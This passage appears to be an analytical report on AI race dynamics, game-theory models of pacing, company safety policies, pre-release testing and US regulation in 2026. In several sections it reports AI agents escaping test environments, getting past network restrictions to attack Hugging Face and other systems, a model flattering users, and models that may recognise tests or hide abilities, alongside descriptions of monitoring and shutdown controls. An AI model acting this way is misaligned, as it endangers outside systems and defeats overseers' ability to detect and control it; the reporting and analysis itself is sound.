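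The payoffs count a catastrophe as the loss of the company's value, but not as the deaths of its staff, their families or anyone else. People who run companies may care about those deaths too. If they believed there was a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, lowering it to 57 percent by themselves would be an enormous achievement. The result helps explain why shareholders would object to a company slowing down alone, but it is weaker evidence that doing so is pointless.

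On the other hand, Gan assumes the companies are identical, so nothing is lost when a rival wins. Anthropic fears that a less careful company would take the lead. In that case, holding back could lower the risk by less than the table suggests, or even raise it.

The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's main scenario, they don't react if one company slows down very slightly, but they would slow down too if the prize were larger and speed up if it were smaller.

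### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without one. They would all build on the same discoveries, so none could get ahead and the prize would no longer be a reason to hurry. Each company's research would also speed up everyone's progress and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the company would weigh the full danger against the benefit of finishing sooner.

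The result is interesting but would make a poor plan. Gan points out that a company that published late would keep a head start, and that anything it kept private would restore the incentive to race. Foreign rivals could also read the discoveries, and the published methods would help anyone trying to get around limits on computing power.

### Where the calculation breaks down

If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, it is never best for three racing companies to put half their computing power into capability research, whatever the reward for finishing early. A shorter takeoff packs the same 75 percent risk into fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous model is riskier and hurrying avoids more of that danger. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals used half their computing power for capability research would do better either to slow almost to a halt or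 to race as fast as possible.

Gan's main figures therefore don't cover a takeoff that many forecasters consider likely. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from nine to 18 months. A very fast takeoff wouldn't necessarily end the race, though. When Gan keeps the reward for a head start at its original level, companies facing a takeoff of nine or 12 months devote 95 percent of their computing power to capability research.

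The calculation also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are lower than that. If the risk is that low, companies would put more than half their computing power into research even if finishing early didn't help them win anything, because they would want the profits sooner and each would ignore most of the danger. Someone who accepts the survey figures should still expect a race, but can't use Gan's estimate of how much the prize contributes to it.

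### Whether rivals would slow down too

The economic models of 2026 disagree most about how rivals would respond. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in Gan's model, more companies make the race more dangerous. When the same total resources are split among more companies, resources shift from safety to speed.

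When more than a certain number of companies are developing AGI, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. Dziuda's explanation is "Because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A company that dropped out would still suffer if another company caused a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win. Giving companies more resources makes AGI more dangerous when there are this many of them, but when there are fewer, it makes AGI arrive sooner and also makes it safer, because they spend enough of the extra on safety.

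But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about a company that moves first. If it convincingly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a company that can easily reverse it gives its rivals little reason to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh are also more hopeful, at least when the danger is high. Their September 2026 paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describes two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger while the more capable model stays within what researchers know how to make safe. Once it goes further, both companies risk losing everything.

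The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profits from going faster:

- **Low danger.** Both companies race, and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
- **Moderate danger.** Both would rather slow down together, but each would race if it expected the other to.
- **High danger.** A company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

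In one example, which uses invented numbers and assumes moderate danger, two evenly matched companies would each earn 16 percent more if both slowed down than if both raced. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. The potential gain is much larger than the loss, although the two cases start from different positions.

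Moderate danger produces what game theorists call a stag hunt. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the usual view of the race, but *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is wrong if the danger is high enough. Let W be the value of winning and D the harm from a catastrophe, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. If its rival holds back, a company or country should hold back too once the chance of catastrophe is above

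W / (W + D)

The threshold risk of catastrophe is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. However, a commenter points out that someone hoping superintelligence will save them from ageing might value winning highly, which would raise the threshold.

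Even in a stag hunt, the best response to a rival that races is to race too. The essay therefore supports an agreement much more than it supports slowing down alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a December 2025 paper, concludes more bleakly that players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a player expects a rival to cause a catastrophe anyway, the size of that catastrophe gives the player no reason to wait.

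Much of the disagreement is over whether a company can change the outcome by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the danger depends only on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses lets safety research catch up, and its rival's work adds no danger unless the rival takes the lead. In Gan's model, each company's work adds its own danger, and companies can't adjust their speed as they learn what others are doing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that speed takes resources directly from safety, while in Gan's model it takes them from customers. None of these models has been tested against how AI companies behave, but in all of them, competition can push companies to go faster than they would choose together.

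### Secrecy and trust

Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress. If rivals learn about a model only at its release, a company can break an agreement and build a lead before anyone responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, moderate danger can support a slowdown only if rivals learn of each other's progress soon enough, though sufficiently high danger supports one however long that takes. METR found that companies had much better models internally than in public, which is a serious obstacle to pacing.

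*Racing to Ruin* adds the question of trust. It assumes that a company that stops can't restart, and that the danger comes from developing new models, so it ends when everyone stops. If each company immediately sees when the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival were not advancing. If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining.

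The same happens if each company thinks its rival is too likely to be one that never stops. With moderate trust, the two may stop immediately or race to ruin. Faster detection can make matters worse for a while, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A company that wants others to follow therefore needs them to see that it has stopped and to believe that it did not stop just to trick them.

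### Whether a careful company can lead a "race to the top"

Some people in the industry hope that a careful leading company can set standards that others copy. Anthropic is the best test of this idea. In September 2023 it was the first company to publish a policy linking its models' abilities to the safeguards they would need, and it promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

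This is good evidence that a leading company can influence what others promise, but weaker evidence that it can influence what they do. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI released a coding model whose score on a test of honesty was well over the company's own limit. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

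On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned several stricter ones, including protection against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

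Anthropic's promise to pause was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note that the first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They had already doubted that the company would pause. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive delay. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company won't follow.

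Others saw the change as a broken commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some people now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A company whose restraint influences competitors can also influence them by weakening its policies.

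The new policy does include a milder form of the race to the top. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective than its own, if it can do so at a similar cost. This could spread inexpensive improvements quickly. Slowing down is different because its main drawback is falling behind, and a company that copied a rival's slowdown would face the same drawback.

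Companies can still pause briefly when a problem is in their own systems, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. A company bears much of the damage from such an accident, through lawsuits, lost customers and new rules, so it has a much stronger private reason to prevent one than to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. OpenAI's pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for long because of a danger the whole industry shares.

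A pause could also change what other people believe about the danger of AI. In all these economic models, companies already know how dangerous AI is, so nobody learns anything about the danger when one of them stops. In reality, competitors and governments disagree about it. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that it took the risk seriously, and might have prompted others to solve the problem together. A company that gave up billions of dollars would be much harder to accuse of hype than one that published an essay. Nobody knows whether this signal would be enough to make rivals stop, but it could make a pause worthwhile even if safety research during the pause achieved little.

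## How release schedules affect safety testing

A company that won't pause still has to decide how long to test each model before releasing it. Competition directly affects this decision, because every extra week of testing costs revenue and gives a rival time to release first. But some people think early release makes AI safer, and OpenAI has based its release policy on that idea.

### Why release early?

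OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases each improved model fairly soon, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to the next one. Sam Altman argued in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that a gradual transition would give the public, governments and institutions time to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write rules.

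The argument holds only if one big jump in capability does more harm than several small jumps that add up to the same thing. Suppose the harm from a jump grows with the square of its size. Splitting one jump into four equal ones then cuts the total harm to a quarter, since 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. If harm rises only in proportion to the size of the jump, splitting it doesn't reduce the total. The first assumption seems more realistic, because schools, courts and security teams can absorb some change each year, and problems pile up when there is more. But this gives no reason to release improvements sooner, since a company could release four modest ones a year, each three months later than planned, without making any of them larger.

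Later releases would, however, widen the gap between what companies have and what the public sees. OpenAI complained in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. If companies keep their best models to themselves, voters and legislators will judge AI by outdated products. METR's tests of internal models suggest that companies were already holding back their best models in early 2026. Companies could keep the public better informed by publishing test results for internal models, but people tend to learn more from using a model than from reading about it.

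Early release also exposes flaws that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's automated tests and small trials had looked good. Users noticed the problem almost immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. However, some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company released the update anyway when it could have investigated their concern first.

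Learning about a model's flaws from its users works best when the flaws are common, easy to notice and not too harmful. It works much less well for a model that behaves properly until it has an opportunity to do serious damage, which is the kind that people worried about misalignment fear most.

### Giving defenders a head start

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advanced AI can help cybersecurity defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan adds that such abilities are unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors catch up. The company therefore wants trusted people across society to have access to defensive tools.

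Strong models can find weaknesses in software, which is a good reason to give them to people who maintain important software. It is a weaker reason to give them to everyone, since attackers would get them on the same day. Defenders also need time to fix the weaknesses they find. OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades, and a hospital with nobody to install updates gains little from learning about more weaknesses in its systems.

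A company can get most of the benefit by releasing a model in stages, to defenders first and the public later. How long the first stage should last depends on how quickly defenders can repair their systems and how soon a rival will release something similar. If the rival is three months behind and most repairs take six, defenders won't finish most repairs before the rival's release, but they will still be better off than if they had started that day.

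Altman now cites society's need to adapt as a reason to slow down. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that companies may have to pace AI development to give society "enough time" to "harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. This is consistent with supporting gradual release, which gives people time to adapt only if they have dealt with one model before the next arrives.

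### Releases that nobody can reverse

OpenAI could withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flattering because the model ran on the company's own servers. A developer that releases a model's weights can't withdraw them, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it.

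Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them afterward. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it was about two months behind the best proprietary models. If those models turned out to be dangerously useful to criminals in the third month after their release, their developers could restrict them, but Moonshot could not restrict copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

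Open weights let outside researchers examine a model much more closely, which can reveal flaws that the developer missed. A developer could get some of the advantages of both hosted and open release by running a model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. It could learn from users while it could still decide not to publish, but rivals might release a better model in the meantime.

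### How much time testers get

OpenAI seems to have spent much less time on at least some pre-release tests in 2025 than in 2023. The figures below come from people who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025 and The Washington Post in July 2024.

| Model | Release | Time reported for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risk |
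| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |

These figures are not directly comparable, because six months was the whole evaluation period for GPT-4, while other people may have tested o3 for longer than the testers who complained. Even so, the Financial Times described a general change from months to days. Rushed tests can make a model look less capable than it is. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into the work. METR, which tested o3 before its release, warned that its testing time had been relatively short and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

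The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released. OpenAI replied that those versions were basically identical to the final ones, that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

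Automation plausibly explains some of the reduction. A computer can repeat thousands of standard questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week in 2023. Automation helps less with work that requires people's time, such as looking for unexpected abilities or arranging for outside specialists to examine a model. It also cannot help much if executives have already announced the launch. According to The Washington Post's sources, OpenAI invited staff to a party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

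OpenAI's later experience with Astra shows why a week can be too short. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI took 25 days to reach this conclusion, even though it was already looking for this ability.

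A company can release models often without shortening the tests for each one. To release a model every six weeks and test each for 12 weeks, it needs to test two models at once. This costs more in staff and chips, and every model is 12 weeks old at launch. Frequent releases force shorter tests only if the company also insists on giving customers each model as soon as it is trained.

### The warnings at OpenAI

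The New York Times reported in September 2026 that, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees had warned top executives about the company's testing. In emails seen by the newspaper, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard, which carried the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said no new security measures followed.

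OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has special channels for them (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had already slowed some of its research.

This is the most direct evidence that a release date affected safety decisions, because the executives gave the date as their reason. OpenAI's own *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also supports the employees' worry about monitoring. It explains that the company had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. But the emails do not establish that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. It might only have helped OpenAI notice the attack sooner.

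Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI employee, blamed OpenAI's problems on poor security and careless training, but thought other AI companies were not much better. If he is right, one company's launch dates can't be the whole explanation, although every company in the industry has rivals and deadlines.

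In October, three former OpenAI employees alleged that the company had fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared that OpenAI would go back on a recent safety commitment. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and had not abandoned the commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Public evidence does not establish which account is right. The dispute could still make other employees more hesitant to raise concerns shortly before a launch, when stopping is most expensive.

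### Safety reports that arrive after the model

Developers usually describe their tests in a document called a model card or system card. If it comes out with the model, customers and researchers can check whether the company looked for the dangers that matter to them. Several companies have published one late or not at all:

- **OpenAI** made its deep research agent available on February 2, 2025 and published the system card on February 25. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card and said that none was needed because the model was not at the frontier.
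- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published a model card on April 16. It said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published its model card on August 20.

In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international commitment to be open about its testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

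When a safety report comes out late, the public has to rely on the company's word for the first few weeks, which may be a large part of the time before the next model. The tests themselves may still have been done on time. Calling a release experimental is a poor reason for delaying the report, since an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if millions of people can use it. OpenAI had a better case for GPT-4.1, provided that it was no more dangerous than models the company had already described.

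### METR's review of Anthropic

A long report does not necessarily settle whether a model is safe. In August 2026, Anthropic released a public version of a detailed *Risk Report* covering its models as of July 15, including an internal-only model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

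METR examined that claim in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, made a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

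A low risk estimate is worrying if it depends mostly on the models being unable to do enough damage, because that reason becomes less reliable with each more capable model. In that case, Anthropic needs to improve its tests and safeguards before the models become capable enough to do it.

More testing time would not solve every problem. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models have hidden abilities, detect testing more often than expected, or change suddenly as they get larger. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, repeating the test for another month will not help. Researchers would need better tests, which take new ideas as well as time to develop.

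METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check claims that depended on evidence outside it. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any content, but it removed nothing, and METR made only small changes that did not alter its conclusions. Interference is therefore unlikely to explain the favourable part of the verdict.

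Earlier in 2026, METR reached a less favourable conclusion about another of Anthropic's claims. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its view that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. An outside reviewer can therefore agree that a model is fairly safe and still reject the argument for it, and METR's willingness to do both makes its reviews more useful. But the reviews arrive late. METR published its October judgment 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered, so neither customers nor Anthropic's staff could use it when deciding whether to trust those models in July.

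### What companies promise if a rival moves first

The leading companies' safety policies all make some allowance for less careful competitors. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, at first only limited how risky a model the company would release or keep developing. OpenAI added an exception for less careful competitors in April 2025. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause even if others do not, and Google DeepMind has made its plans depend partly on what others do.

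| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: no release above a medium risk, and no further development above a high one | April 2025: it may lower its safeguards if a rival has a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | 2023: it would pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place | February 2026: it would delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant |
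| Google DeepMind | May 2024: it aimed to put its new safety procedures into practice by early 2025 | February 2025: whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's exception has the most detailed conditions. To use it, the company must confirm that the rival's model has changed the risk, announce publicly that it is using the exception, and judge that doing so would not add much to the overall danger. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions would make it hard to use the exception secretly, but the last one gives limited protection, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still have the stronger ones.

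The case for the exception is fairly strong for misuse. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one company, another company prevents less harm by withholding it. The case is much weaker for accidents and misalignment, because a rival's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with a "high" ability, and also during development for a model with a "critical" ability. An exception that depends on rivals makes little sense for the safeguards during development, which are partly meant to protect people from a model that nobody has released.

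The people who judge these conditions also have a stake in the launch. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This could work well if the committee is willing to delay a product, but the employees' account of the answer they got in 2026 is a reason for doubt.

OpenAI may relax its safety requirements when a rival is less careful, whereas Anthropic promises to slow down only when it is ahead. A company in the lead loses less by delaying, so Anthropic might really keep a promise limited to that situation. But it can be hard to know who is ahead when rivals have unreleased models, and a company in second place could be developing something just as dangerous.

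Google DeepMind's wording leaves it the most freedom, because "similar" procedures could mean almost anything and the company lists no steps it must take first. However, it strengthened another part of its policy in September 2025 by extending its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. This change matters more for limiting the dangers of automated research than another week of testing before a public launch would.

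OpenAI could also change its exception soon, since it announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals with its legal obligations, which would apply whatever a competitor did.

### When OpenAI did stop

In summer 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work although its rivals had not agreed to do the same. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed them one by one as it improved their security. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. When OpenAI described these measures on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones.

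OpenAI slowed Astra's development because its framework required it to keep work on hold wherever security was not good enough for a possible critical ability. OpenAI also expected to do more testing before any release, which the framework required too, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is better evidence for company policies than a written promise because the rule delayed one of OpenAI's most valuable products.

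The stricter security had other drawbacks. OpenAI began to monitor all reinforcement learning and tool-based testing of its stronger models, and this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within half an hour of detecting something suspicious. Staff would then have another half-hour to show that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the work.

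On September 20, an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The incident shows that a month of stricter security had not made the training environment secure, although OpenAI's detection time had improved from days to minutes.

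OpenAI responded with a second pause, from September 20 to October 1. It covered training and testing of the most capable models and other internal work in which those models used tools, but ChatGPT and other products continued as normal. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI did not restart the affected training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

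In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the changes that followed. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI continually uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the restrictions. A model needs a review before staff can start using it and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the system stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. That excludes the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do, which took much longer in both incidents.

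OpenAI also wants to prepare a safety case for its frontier training runs, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document a run's safety before continuing it. Testing would then be part of development instead of happening just before launch. But the company considers a full safety case a long-term aim, because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

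The pauses were too short for much general safety research. At the rate Gan assumes in his main scenario, 11 days of ordinary research would lower the later danger by only about 3 percent. The pauses were useful because OpenAI had specific faults to repair and could tell when it had repaired them. The company expects to pause again as new problems appear, which is realistic, but each of these pauses began only after something had gone wrong.

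Anthropic also stopped some work. After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests, it disclosed three in which models had got out of test environments run with outside partners. It blamed mistakes in network setup. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze changes to some training environments and paused training it considered non-essential. Moving the engineers probably slowed product work the most, since they would otherwise have been preparing the next release.

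## How a fast pace affects lawmaking and regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own safety measures after the incidents of summer 2026, and they could relax them. A government could make such measures compulsory for every developer, but it would have to agree on a law, define what the law covers and hire people who can enforce it, all while the models keep improving.

### Why governments fall behind

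Defining a law's terms can take longer than passing it. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a think tank's commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) expects a similar dispute over what counts as a "critical safety incident" in AI.

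Rules that follow a yearly cycle also have more to cover when progress speeds up. OpenAI suggests that an outside auditor check each large developer once a year. If models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, each audit has to cover what used to be two years of progress.

Governments also lack people who can test the models. A House draft from June 2026 implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking 300 times as much from investors in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Khan thinks computing power for the tests is fairly cheap, but specialists can earn far more at an AI company. Special hiring rules would let CAISI recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap. Many of the best candidates have also worked for the companies they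 would be testing. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan suggests that government staff could assess them directly instead of waiting for a private auditing industry to develop.

Evidence often arrives after the decision it should inform, as METR's October review of Anthropic's July models did. There is also no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with AI companies, which would give those companies a large say in what counts as dangerous. Until a measure exists, a law can require developers to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but regulators will struggle to enforce a limit.

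Legislators may also misjudge how quickly the problem is growing. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year. At that rate, an industry doubles in just over three years, by which time a forecast of no growth would be half the actual figure.

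Fear of falling behind China also gives governments a political reason to delay rules, even when they have the staff and evidence to write them.

### The case for waiting

Winter and Bullock agree that law struggles to keep up with AI, but they think detailed early rules would make things worse. They assume that AI as significant as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it. They also assume that building a competent regulator takes years. They therefore argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on expertise, secure testing, better information and flexible legal powers. They would accept a 95 percent chance that a given measure achieved nothing, because even a small improvement in how the transition goes would be worth the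 money.

Their main historical example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better. They add that regulation is hard to change once companies and officials have adapted to it.

The obsolete law on home taping shows that legislators can regulate the wrong thing, but it did little harm. Nuclear power is a better example of the harm regulation can do. Winter and Bullock write that excessive regulation arguably kept nuclear power too expensive to replace dirtier energy, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. Early rules on AI could similarly delay cures, as Barnett fears. But Winter and Bullock also argue against libertarians who would leave AI to the market, on the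 grounds that nobody wants private citizens to be free to buy nuclear weapons.

Winter and Bullock's advice depends on having enough time. They published it in April 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and before the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for superhuman AI researchers to 2027. If that forecast is right, a regulator that takes several years to set up will be ready too late. Winter and Bullock accept that substantive rules could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that this is starting to happen, though they caused little damage.

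Lawmakers also have options between strict regulation now and waiting. Requiring companies to report incidents or publish safety plans restricts them very little and gives officials information they need to write better rules later. The argument against early regulation applies much more strongly to a law that fixes a single technical test or computing threshold for years.

### What urgency has produced

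Alarm about AI has made the White House act quickly several times. In May, after Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do, the administration was reportedly considering a working group to oversee testing before release. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, called this a possible "significant pivot". An executive order in early June set up voluntary checks before release, and later that month the administration temporarily banned two Anthropic models.

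These measures came quickly because a president can sign an order or invite company heads to lunch without waiting for both chambers of Congress to agree. But an order can end just as quickly, and a voluntary check gives officials no way to stop a developer that refuses it. The ban shows that the administration can also compel companies at short notice, which gives them less warning of what the government will require than a law would.

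In October, three weeks after Amodei called for pacing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence would lead it, and its members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such senior officials could get agencies to cooperate quickly, but they would still need technical staff to tell them what a model can do.

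### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and it calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

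1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
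4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training as well as public use, which is a strength because the worst incidents of the summer happened inside the companies. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the accord sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI and no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers gives anyone outside a company the power to delay a model.

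The layers of oversight will help only if executives heed them. OpenAI already had a board committee overseeing safety when its executives put the release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings. An independent auditor might have pressed harder, but an auditor the company hires and pays has a reason not to press too hard.

The people at the White House disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The accord's text is consistent with Amodei's reading, since it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures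 into law, though it gives no date.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But the United States still had no federal standard for frontier AI in early December 2026. The table lists the main proposals on frontier safety.

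| Proposal | Main content | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan | Audits of the leading developers twice a year, and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Discussion draft in June; House Democrats rejected it within hours |
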